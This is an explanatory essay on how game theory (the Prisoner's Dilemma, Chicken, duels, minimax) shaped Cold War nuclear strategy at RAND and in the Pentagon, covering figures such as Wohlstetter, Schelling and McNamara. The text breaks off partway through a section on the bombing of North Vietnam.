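# Game theory in Cold War nuclear strategy: its influence, its critics, and the weight due to formal models of AI competition

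## Basic game theory and the problem of nuclear deterrence

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out its first general form in a 1944 book, a year before the first atomic bombs fell. Over the next two decades American researchers applied it to nuclear war, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force.

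Early opinions of this work were divided. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) collects some of them. One Pentagon analyst in the 1940s hoped the theory would work, as people in 1942 had hoped the bomb would. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who had organised British wartime operational research, thought in 1961 that its influence had been "almost wholly detrimental". Historians still disagree about whether game theory guided nuclear policy much at all. Their disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence too, because researchers describe competition in that field with the same small games.

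### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory deals with opponents who anticipate each other's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Someone kicking the rock has to consider its weight and the slope, but a person may see the kick coming and kick back.

A *player* is anyone whose decision affects the result, whether a person, a firm or a government. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what the player will do in every possible situation. A *payoff*, or utility, is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. Often the numbers only rank the outcomes, so 4 is better than 3 by an unspecified amount. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the numbers matter too. Payoffs are supposed to cover everything the player cares about, including matters of conscience. Whoever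 builds the model has to choose them, because the mathematics doesn't supply them, and much of the later argument about nuclear strategy is really about who chose the numbers and why.

In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive might have for choosing a particular bridge, so the fugitive does best to pick at random. If all three bridges are otherwise safe, the fugitive escapes two times in three, whatever the pursuer does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was strongest when applied to contests like this.

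Nuclear war is a *non-zero-sum game* because both sides can lose it. In such games, both sides can gain or both can lose, so their interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

The discussion below relies mainly on two more terms. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is better for a player whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

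### Three games about arming

Take two rival states, A and B. Each must either arm or show restraint, without knowing what the other has chosen. Rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and write A's payoff first in each cell. One plausible ranking gives the *Prisoner's Dilemma*:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A does better by arming (4 against 3). If B arms, A still does better by arming (2 against 1). Arming is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by the same reasoning for B. So both arm and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two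 prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

Talking does not help here, because a government that believes its rival's promise of restraint has even more to gain by arming. It follows that governments should distrust promises and either change the payoffs, for instance with inspections and penalties, or make the game a long one. If the same two players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, each can threaten to answer a defection with a later one of its own, and steady cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Robert Aumann, a mathematician, proved a general version of this result in 1959. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the Nobel prize that Aumann shared with the economist Thomas Schelling, explains the proof.

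Now swap the two lowest payoffs, so that the worst outcome is the one in which both arm. This is *Chicken*, in which each wants the other to give way and mutual refusal is the worst outcome for both:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither side now has a dominant strategy. Each should arm if it expects the other to give way, and give way if it expects the other to arm. There are two equilibria in which exactly one side arms, and each side prefers the one in which it is the side that arms. The advice is therefore to commit first and visibly, so that the rival has to back down. This is dangerous because the rival can follow the same advice, and then neither side backs down.

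Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both sides act at random. If B arms with probability q, A expects 4 − 3q from arming and 3 − q from restraint, and the two are equal when q is one half. Each side then arms half the time, and disaster happens one time in four. If the payoff to the side that gives way rises from 2 to 2.5, q falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 16%. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes from its own version of the game, a dispute over territory, that making defeat easier to bear lowers the risk of war. O'Neill traces the use of the teenage dare as an image of the arms race to the philosopher Bertrand Russell in 1957, and the game's payoff table to the mathematician Anatol Rapoport in 1965, both of whom were peace activists.

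Go back to the Prisoner's Dilemma and swap the two highest payoffs instead. Each state now likes mutual restraint best of all:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, the latter because neither side wants to be the only one without weapons. Doubt keeps the two sides from mutual restraint, the better equilibrium, and the remedy is reassurance. A show of resolve could win a game of Chicken but might prevent cooperation here.

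Whether A should hold back depends on how confident it is that B will do the same. If the payoffs measure how much A values each outcome, and p is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, A expects 4p + (1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so restraint is better when p is above one half. If the payoff for restraint against an armed rival is lowered from 1 to 0, as in the Academy's version, p must exceed two thirds. If it is lowered to −10, p must exceed twelve thirteenths, or about 92 per cent. Two states that both want peace above everything will therefore arm if they are a little unsure of each other and being unarmed against an armed rival is bad enough. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, treats the cost of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer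 make others less safe.

The assurance game and the Prisoner's Dilemma can both end with two armed states. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) distinguishes between two prisoners who both confess. One confesses out of fear and would stay silent if sure that the partner would too, while the other would confess even if the partner's silence were guaranteed. An arms race alone does not reveal which prisoner a government resembles, and the remedies differ. An analyst who models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma has already assumed that each side would most like to cheat a trusting rival.

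The choice of which outcomes to include can be as slanted as the choice of payoffs. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared the cases in which Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, and both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither did.

### Why vulnerable forces invite attack

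Strategists distinguish a *first strike*, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, from a *second strike*, retaliation by forces that survive one. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the view, held by many commentators in the 1950s, that peace followed more or less automatically once both superpowers had the bomb. One of his targets was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten obsolete bombers.

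Rovere's example works only if the ten bombs arrive. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, each in the strongest shelter imaginable, a bomber's chance of surviving an attack of that size would be about one in a million. Survival is also only one of six requirements he listed for a retaliatory force, and the number of bombs on each side is a poor guide to whether a force meets them. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. It must survive the attack, and someone must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. It must then reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

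A force that could do terrible damage in a first strike but very little in retaliation is worse than a weak deterrent, because it gives the enemy a reason to attack to remove the danger and gives its owner a reason to use it early. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* calls a vulnerable American bomber fleet "an urgent invitation". If both sides have such forces, fear alone can start a war. Schelling compared the situation to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. This is the assurance game with the −10 payoff.

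This analysis led strategists to aim for *strategic stability*, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. An uncomfortable implication is that a government trying to keep the peace should protect its missiles before its cities, because a country whose cities are safe from retaliation has less reason to refrain from attacking.

Wohlstetter's reasoning has held up better than his forecast. He warned in 1958 that the coming Minuteman and Polaris missiles would not guarantee deterrence. According to The Defense Post (2024), the nuclear balance turned out not to be delicate, mainly because those missiles, in use from 1960, gave the United States a force that could survive an attack and retaliate.

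### Why a threat of mutual ruin is hard to believe

Secure weapons ensure that a government can retaliate, but they don't ensure that it would. Suppose an attacker is considering seizing the territory of a defender's ally, and the defender threatens a nuclear reply that would ruin both countries. If the attacker holds back, it gets a payoff of 2 and the defender gets 3. If it attacks and the defender gives way, the attacker gets 3 and the defender gets 2. If it attacks and the defender carries out the threat, both get 0.

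Game theorists solve such a sequence from the end, by backward induction. Once attacked, the defender gets 2 by giving way and 0 by retaliating, so it gives way. The attacker foresees this and attacks. Yet "hold back" together with "retaliate if attacked" is also a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker does worse by attacking a defender who will retaliate, and the defender loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. This equilibrium depends on a threat that the defender would be better off not carrying out if attacked. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten, building on Schelling's analysis of commitment, gave a formal rule for discarding such equilibria.

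In this example, a threat can deter an attacker who only half believes it. If the attacker thinks retaliation will come with probability r, an attack is worth 3(1 − r), which is less than the 2 from not attacking as soon as r is above one third. The example doesn't explain why the attacker would believe the threat even that much. One reason, which Schelling proposed, is that a crisis can lead to nuclear war by accident even if neither government would choose it.

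### Game theory and its neighbours

Many claims about the influence of game theory are actually about other methods, and *decision theory* is the easiest to confuse with it. A decision theorist assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves and picks the action with the best expected result. The two-thirds threshold in the assurance game belongs to decision theory because p came from A's guess about B, while the one-half in Chicken belongs to game theory because it was derived from both sides' payoffs. O'Neill points out that several famous early matrices on deterrence, including those of Daniel Ellsberg and Glenn Snyder in 1961, contain assumed probabilities and no equilibrium. When Alexander George and Richard Smoke presented Snyder's model in an influential 1974 book, they left out his probabilities of a Soviet attack, which turned a decision problem into a game and made it seem that game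 theory had entered the field earlier than it had.

*Systems analysis* compares the costs and effects of alternative forces or policies, usually without solving a game. Wohlstetter's article, for example, compares the cost of dispersing bombers to one more base with the much lower cost of one more Soviet weapon to destroy it, and asks how well each weapon would clear each of the six hurdles. Wohlstetter does consider what a sensible Soviet planner would do, but generals were thinking about their opponents in this way long before 1944. O'Neill makes this point in reply to the writer Fred Kaplan, who had offered Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable bases as a case of game theory's influence.

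In *wargaming*, people play the sides in a conflict. It is often confused with game theory because the names are similar. The RAND report *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, for example, describes RAND's SAFE Game as a means of exploring how each side's budgets, aims and bureaucratic efficiency would affect its weapons buying and strike plans over ten years. Such an exercise can be instructive without involving an equilibrium. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated in 1965 that his institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that the pages discussing concepts from game theory could be counted on one hand. He wrote that nuclear strategists used gaming a great deal but did not use game theory in any formal sense.

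### What it means for a theory to influence policy

"Influence" also needs a careful definition. The strongest claim of influence is *derivation*, meaning that someone stated assumptions, solved the game and recommended the solution. O'Neill's test for a game model fits this claim because it requires a precise statement of assumptions and a derivation of each party's best strategy. He finds almost nothing in the classical literature on nuclear strategy that passes this test. Brennan's shelf is similar evidence.

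Neither finding rules out that the theory supplied *concepts*. An official who has never solved a matrix may still see a crisis differently after learning that a conflict can be non-zero-sum, or that two peaceful states can frighten each other into war. But it is hard to prove where the idea came from. Xenophon, writing in the fourth century BC, had already described how fear can start a war no one wants, as Schelling himself noted.

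A theory can also lend *authority* to advice that strategists reached by other means. The mathematics may make the advice harder to challenge even if the argument doesn't depend on it. O'Neill reads Rapoport as making a related charge, that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that pure reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas. Testing this would require evidence of how strategists presented their advice and what officials and the public thought it was based on, which counting equations cannot provide.

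## Game theory at RAND, 1946–1957

Game theory reached RAND through wartime work on bombing. In 1945 the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had directed the US government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the war, proposed a common scale for comparing the gains and losses of different air operations, which he called "military worth". He wrote that it was close to the economist's idea of utility, and he urged his readers to read von Neumann and Morgenstern on the subject. Weintraub (2016) follows the idea from there in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, drawing on the work of the historian Paul Erickson. The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946 along the lines of Weaver's panel. Its first recruit, John Williams, became its chief mathematician and steered his staff towards any game theory that might help build a mathematical theory of air warfare.

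Young mathematicians were available for this work because the US Navy's research office supported a seminar at Princeton under Albert Tucker. John Nash and Lloyd Shapley belonged to that circle, and both spent time at RAND. Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists describes how eagerly Williams assembled a team. The team applied the theory to tactics. O'Neill concludes that the larger hopes for it were not fulfilled, because almost no RAND game model of international relations or grand strategy has ever been found.

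### Duels, pursuits and missiles

In the late 1940s Shapley, Richard Bellman, David Blackwell and others at RAND worked out a theory of duels. Suppose a fighter is closing on a bomber and each has one shot. A shot from far off will probably miss, but whoever waits may be hit first. In a "noisy" duel, each crew knows when the other has fired, so if the bomber fires and misses, the fighter can close in until it is certain to hit.

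Let a be the fighter's accuracy at a given range and b the bomber's. If the fighter fires first, it destroys the bomber with probability a. If the bomber fires first, the fighter destroys it whenever the bomber misses, which has probability 1 − b. At long range a is less than 1 − b, so the fighter would rather let the bomber fire first. At short range the reverse is true. Both should therefore fire at the range where a equals 1 − b. If they are equally accurate, each hits half the time at that range. In a silent duel neither crew knows whether the other has fired, so neither can exploit a miss, and each should choose its moment of firing at random.

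A duel of this kind is zero-sum only if the analyst ignores some of what is at stake. O'Neill explains that because atomic bombs were so destructive, the analysts counted only the chance of destroying the bomber and ignored whether the fighter survived. RAND's mathematicians also studied how fighters pursue bombers, and this work gave rise to a new branch of mathematics, differential games. In the late 1950s they turned to missiles that crews had to raise out of their shelters before launch. The defender chose when to fire, the attacker chose when its warheads would arrive, and the payoff was the number of missiles that got away. By 1962 the United States was deploying missiles that launched directly from their silos, which made the problem less relevant.

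Researchers at RAND and elsewhere applied similar mathematics to search problems and missile defence. During the war the physicist Philip Morse analysed how a submarine should pass through a corridor of varying width, surfacing for part of the way, while patrols decide where to look. O'Neill doubts that Morse's solution ever directed a real decision, and reports that later search games produced few usable results. Missile defence proved more tractable. In Prim–Read theory, which one of its two originators set out in 1957, a defender divides interceptors among several sites and the attacker, knowing the division, decides how many warheads to send to each. Some deployments are best however many warheads the attacker has, so the defender can plan without knowing that number.

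### A worked example with two bases

A much smaller problem shows what these models required. A defender has two air bases, worth 3 and 1, and can protect only one. An attacker can strike only one. Neither knows the other's choice, a protected base survives, and an unprotected one is lost if struck. The defender's losses are:

| | Attacker strikes large base | Attacker strikes small base |
|---|---|---|
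| Defender protects large base | 0 | 1 |
| Defender protects small base | 3 | 0 |

A defender who always protects the large base will always lose the small one. If the defender instead protects the large base with probability p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) from a strike on the large base and p from a strike on the small one. The attacker will choose the target with the greater expected loss, so the defender should minimize that loss by making the two equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 0.75, and the expected loss is 0.75 wherever the attacker strikes.

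Let q be the chance that the attacker strikes the large base. The expected loss is 1 − q if the defender protects the large base and 3q if the defender protects the small one. These are equal when q is one quarter. The attacker should therefore strike the less valuable base three times in four, because the defender is usually guarding the other one. This mix guarantees the attacker an expected gain of 0.75, which is also the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee. Game theorists call this solution *minimax* because each player minimises the opponent's maximum expected gain.

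Soldiers did make random choices of this sort in practice. O'Neill cites a 1955 account of British convoys in Malaya, which insurgents could either storm or snipe at. Each day the British officer hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade's guess decided which defensive formation the convoy would use.

In the example, protecting the large base three times in four limits the defender's expected loss to 0.75, whatever the attacker's motives. This calculation requires that the two bases be valued on a single scale and that the attacker be unable to find out which one is protected. If the attacker can find out, mixing is useless, and the best the defender can do is protect the large base and lose 1. Mixing also doesn't help if the defence saves a protected base less than two thirds of the time, in which case the defender should always guard the large base.

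Planners could count the aircraft on each base and test the interceptors, but they had nothing similar to count for nuclear war as a whole. When Herbert Goldhamer, Andrew Marshall and Nathan Leites tried to analyse American strategic policy at RAND in 1959, they polled their colleagues for estimates of how much the Soviet leaders would value various outcomes of a war. They described a tree of moves in several stages but, as O'Neill points out, left out some of the payoffs and probabilities needed to define a game, including the payoff for an American surrender.

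The tactical models also changed how people understood game theory. The defender's problem above is to make the greater of two simple expressions as small as possible. This is a *linear programme*, a type of problem for which George Dantzig devised a general method in 1947. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered their theory as an alternative to the optimisation they saw in economics. Weintraub reports Erickson's view that the military mathematicians turned the two-person zero-sum game into a special case of optimisation.

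### The Flood–Dresher experiment

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher tested the newer theory of non-zero-sum games on people at RAND. They had two colleagues play the same game 100 times, communicating only through their moves. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in pennies. With the moves labelled, and Row's payoff first, they were:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
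|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs that favour Column. In any equilibrium, both players would have defected every time, earning Row nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents.

Those earnings show how often the players cooperated. Three times Row's pennies plus twice Column's is 3½ in a round of mutual cooperation and 1 in any other round. The sum over all 100 rounds was 250, so both players cooperated in 60 of them. Row's total then implies that Column alone cooperated in ten more rounds than Row alone did. Rosser (2013) tells a second-hand story that fits these figures if the economist Armen Alchian was Row. In it, Alchian's opponent, a mathematician, tried cooperating first, and Alchian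 was slow to respond. Cooperation then broke down just before the end.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people don't generally choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a principle of splitting the difference would describe such games better, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed adding one to the theory. In comments that they printed with their report, Nash objected that the players had played one long game, in which each could respond to the other's earlier moves, rather than 100 separate games.

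Backward induction from the last round still leads both players to defect throughout the long game. But Nash thought nobody could be expected to reason through 100 rounds. He considered a different pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. He called this pair "very nearly at equilibrium", and the payoffs support that description. Row can gain at most half a penny by departing from it, and Column at most one penny, in each case by defecting in the last round. If the game had no known end, the pair could be a true equilibrium. Nash was surprised at how much money the two players had wasted: "One would have thought them more rational." He suggested rotating the opponents and hiding their choices until the end, so that each round would be a separate game.

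Flood and Dresher kept to their own interpretation. One pair of colleagues playing for pennies could not settle the matter, and later experiments found much less cooperation, which *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Lave (1960) at RAND, tried to explain. Still, RAND's mathematicians knew from the start that intelligent people might not play the equilibrium, and that it was hard even to say which game they were playing.

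### Von Neumann and preventive war

The best-known charge against game theory from these years is that it led von Neumann to favour preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it became more dangerous. In 1957 the journalist Clay Blair attributed this remark to him: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Von Neumann reportedly added that if the answer was five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

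Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, thinks this followed from the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection and waiting as cooperation. Field argues that a rational, self-interested government does better by attacking, whatever the enemy does, as long as an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's ability or will to retaliate. Nor can cooperation develop over repeated play, because a nuclear war would end the game. Field accepts this logic and concludes that the theory must be a poor guide to how people behave, since the war never came.

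Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, objects to both the history and the logic of Field's argument. Field's main source for von Neumann's view is William Poundstone, who wrote that probably nobody around 1950 explicitly thought of the conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Poundstone found it more plausible that von Neumann saw a zero-sum game, if he saw a game at all. On the logic, Zagare argues that players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma choose without knowing each other's choice, so neither can gain by moving first. Zagare also works through a version in which one side moves and the other responds. Both still attack, with the same payoffs as before, so moving first still brings no advantage.

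Zagare's second argument is stronger against attacking early than against attacking at all. Attacking is still the dominant strategy in his table, so a government with those payoffs should attack, but the table gives no reason to do so at one o'clock rather than five. There would be a reason if an early strike disarmed the enemy, but that is a different game. Field's version also requires each government to prefer a successful surprise attack to continued peace. Whether American leaders did is a question about their aims, and President Eisenhower, for one, approved a policy paper in 1954 that rejected preventive war.

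Other evidence counts against Field's account of where the idea came from. O'Neill, citing the physicist Herbert York, reports that von Neumann kept game concepts out of his thinking on international affairs. Field himself shows that many people reached similar conclusions without the Prisoner's Dilemma. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell argued for preventive action in November 1948, more than a year before Flood and Dresher ran their experiment. Williams argued forcefully for it at RAND too. Von Neumann may have found that the game suited a view he already held, but Field cites no statement in which von Neumann derives the policy from the game.

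### The bomber-basing study

RAND's most celebrated work of the early 1950s was a study by Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues of where the Air Force should base its bombers and how it should refuel them. It was not a work of game theory. Their 1954 report compared overseas bases with bases in the United States, from which bombers would refuel in the air or at stops abroad. It found that bombers stationed near the Soviet Union were vulnerable to surprise attack, and it favoured basing them at home and refuelling them on the ground overseas.

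This was *systems analysis*, a term coined by the RAND mathematician Edwin Paxson. In an invented example, 100 bombers at forward bases cost 100 units and 20 would survive an attack, while 100 bombers at distant bases cost 150 units and 60 would survive. The distant bases cost more in total but less per surviving bomber, at 2½ units instead of 5. An analyst would then check whether the result changed with a heavier attack, a shorter warning or more expensive fuel.

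Wohlstetter assumed a Soviet attack in this calculation, so he could show that the bases were vulnerable without working out the best Soviet strategy. He needed facts about distances, costs and bomb damage, which people could dispute directly. Field recounts that strategists argued fiercely over whether to shelter the bombers underground, disperse them or buy more. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, dismissed the problem because he trusted secret reconnaissance flights to give him enough warning to launch his aircraft. By the 1960s, according to Weintraub, systems analysis dominated RAND's work.

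### Two Cold War games

The basing study left out politics. In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND tried to account for it with wargames, which both groups called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares the two efforts.

The mathematicians, led by Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, ran their game in 1954. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, sabotage or go to war. Fixed rules determined the results. If neither side had recently suffered an attack, a target hit by a hydrogen bomb lost half its capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its forces. Helmer wanted political experts to supply the assumptions beforehand, not to exercise judgement during play. A player was to act as "something like an analogue computer". The designers hoped to use the game to test real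 strategies.

In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union first attacked each other with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing an artificial Middle East then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war. RAND's social scientists complained that the political model was unrealistic. Helmer replied that he had never aimed for detailed realism, though he still hoped such a game could become the basis of a model of international politics.

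Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and others in the social science division responded with a game of their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played governments, and three State Department officials joined the last round. Players had no fixed list of moves, but referees ruled out implausible actions and could leak a team's secret plans to its rivals. A committee called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. In one episode, the Soviet team adopted a peaceful foreign policy while modernising its forces, and the NATO teams began arguing over whether their strategy for a war in Europe made sense.

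Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. One participant, W. P. Davison, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make the decisions. Emery infers that the game's realism engaged the players' emotions and moral intuitions in a way the mathematicians' percentages had not.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The two games differed in their players, rules, secrecy and realism, and Emery acknowledges that the records don't explain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to bomb. The social scientists had also told every team except the American one to behave as it thought its real government would. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the instructions themselves encouraged restraint.

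Later games give firmer evidence of caution. The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reid Pauly studied 26 games played there between 1958 and 1972 and found nuclear use in only two. The players seldom gave moral reasons for holding back, and talked mostly about deterrence, practicality and reputation.

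## Game theory and American deterrence doctrine, 1961–1980

RAND's analysts came closest to power under President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had run the Ford Motor Company and liked quantitative arguments. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, came from RAND as a consultant, and Li (2016) places him among the first civilian strategists to gain significant influence over the Pentagon's decisions. Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist, had moved to the Pentagon in 1960 and later headed its systems analysis office. According to Sent's *Some Like it Cold* (2006), Schelling turned down a job as the Pentagon's arms control deputy but recommended his friend John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, and promised to advise him.

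### The Berlin games of 1961

East Germany closed the border in Berlin on 13 August 1961. Nine days later Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked senior officials to spend a weekend playing out the crisis. In *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, Nitze (1961) gave the event the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because he thought misinterpretations could do a lot of damage at such a moment.

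A Red team of four would act for the Soviet government and a Blue team of four for the American one. They would start from a scenario in which military action was imminent or under way. In each round, both teams would write down a strategy at the same time, setting out the moves they expected from the other side and their response to each. A control team would then work out the results of the two strategies, add events in other countries, and give each side different intelligence. After four rounds, the teams would read each other's records and judge the likely outcome.

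A strategy in this exercise was close to what game theorists mean by the word, probably because Schelling had helped devise the format a year earlier. But nobody assigned payoffs or looked for an equilibrium. Nitze wanted the players to explore what each side could do, not what it would do, and he warned that such a game could not predict outcomes or test policies because it had "too many arbitrary elements". The Hoover Institution's *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961* (1961) describes the game's purpose more ambitiously than Nitze did, as testing how America should respond.

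Officials played the first game on 8–11 September and another at Camp David three weeks later. Schelling wrote provocative scenarios for them but, as Sent recounts, couldn't provoke a war or get either side to consider nuclear weapons seriously. A participant in the games of those years told the broadcaster WGBH that the control team often fed the players false information to make them more aggressive, and that this rarely worked. The same participant learned that speed often mattered more than numbers, since a platoon available within a day might do a job that would later need a company. In another game, the NATO allies tested a plan that fixed their decisions in advance for each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, the players agreed that the plan had mainly changed the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in.

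It is hard to find a presidential decision that came out of these weekend games. Kennedy had already sent a battle group up the Autobahn to Berlin on 20 August, before Nitze proposed the game. Schelling's ideas may have had more influence than his exercises. In July he had argued in a paper for the White House that if NATO used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should aim to put pressure on Moscow rather than win a battle. The contingency plan that Kennedy approved in October included a few nuclear strikes to demonstrate American will, as a step before general nuclear war. This closely matches Schelling's argument, but scientists on the atomic bomb project had already suggested a demonstration to the US government in 1945.

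Some of Kennedy's staff thought the Pentagon's existing war plan catastrophic and, as the National Security Archive describes, proposed a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union if fighting broke out over Berlin. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Nitze's list of possible players, sent Kennedy's military adviser a memorandum on strategic air planning three days before the first game. Planning such an attack meant comparing targets, bombers and casualties, which is systems analysis. Kennedy knew of the plan but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

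### Sparing cities, 1962

In a speech at the University of Michigan on 16 June 1962, McNamara described how the United States would fight a nuclear war if the Soviets launched a major attack on NATO. It would aim at the enemy's forces, not at civilians, and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities, which would give Moscow a strong reason to spare American ones. Kaufmann had helped write the speech, and NATO ministers had heard a secret version in Athens in May.

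This "no cities" doctrine treats even nuclear war as a non-zero-sum game, since both enemies would still want to save their cities. It also resembles an assurance game. But McNamara's advisers did not derive it by solving a game. Bernard Brodie had argued at RAND for sparing cities about ten years earlier. In Athens, McNamara used casualty estimates to argue for the doctrine. A war in 1966 might kill about 75 million Americans if the Soviets attacked cities as well as military targets, and about 25 million if they attacked only military targets.

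An analyst can produce such figures without asking whether the Soviets would cooperate. Soviet writers rejected the idea, and they had reason to be suspicious, because a force able to destroy their missiles would be most useful in a first strike. McNamara also had a political aim. He used the Michigan speech to criticise small independent nuclear forces, which Britain had and France was building, because a restrained war needed a single command. The doctrine also became expensive, because the Air Force could ask for more missiles as the number of Soviet missiles to hit grew. By the end of 1963 McNamara had stopped using the doctrine to decide how many to buy.

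### The assured-destruction figures

McNamara's new standard was *assured destruction*, the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on an enemy after absorbing its first strike. In 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered the requirement to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

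McNamara's staff estimated in the late 1960s what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union:

| Warheads delivered | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The second hundred warheads would kill another 6 per cent of the population. Between 400 and 800 warheads, each extra hundred would kill just over 2 per cent, and between 1,200 and 1,600, less than 1 per cent. Industry was concentrated in a few cities, so going from 400 warheads to 1,600 would destroy only another 1 per cent of it. Enthoven later explained that the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines mainly because more would not have been worth the cost.

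So the percentages came from the shape of this curve, not from evidence about how much damage would deter the Soviet leaders, who might have given up an attack for fear of losing a single city. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, made a similar point in 1969. A game model would have needed Soviet payoffs, and the assured-destruction standard contains none. Strategists did contribute the requirement that the force be able to do this damage after a first strike. That requirement goes back to Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable bombers and to the idea of strategic stability.

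The standard was also politically useful because it gave McNamara a limit to cite against the Air Force's requests. It had much less effect on what the missiles were aimed at. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, notes that the American war plan had contained most of the relevant military targets since 1962, including the years when assured destruction was the declared policy. McNamara's statements to Congress, read alone, could easily mislead a historian about how the United States planned to use its weapons.

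### The bombing of North Vietnam

The most serious accusation against Schelling's theory concerns Vietnam, where the United States used no nuclear weapons. In a 2005 *Slate* article, reprinted in part by the History News Network, the journalist Fred Kaplan wrote that Schelling had played a "crucial role" in the strategy of controlled escalation and punitive bombing there. Schelling regarded war as violent bargaining. He distinguished deterrence, which keeps an enemy from acting, from *compellence*, which makes an enemy act, and held that it was the threat of more pain that would persuade the enemy. According to Kaplan, Johnson and McNamara adopted this concept in 1964 when they looked for ways to put pressure on North Vietnam.

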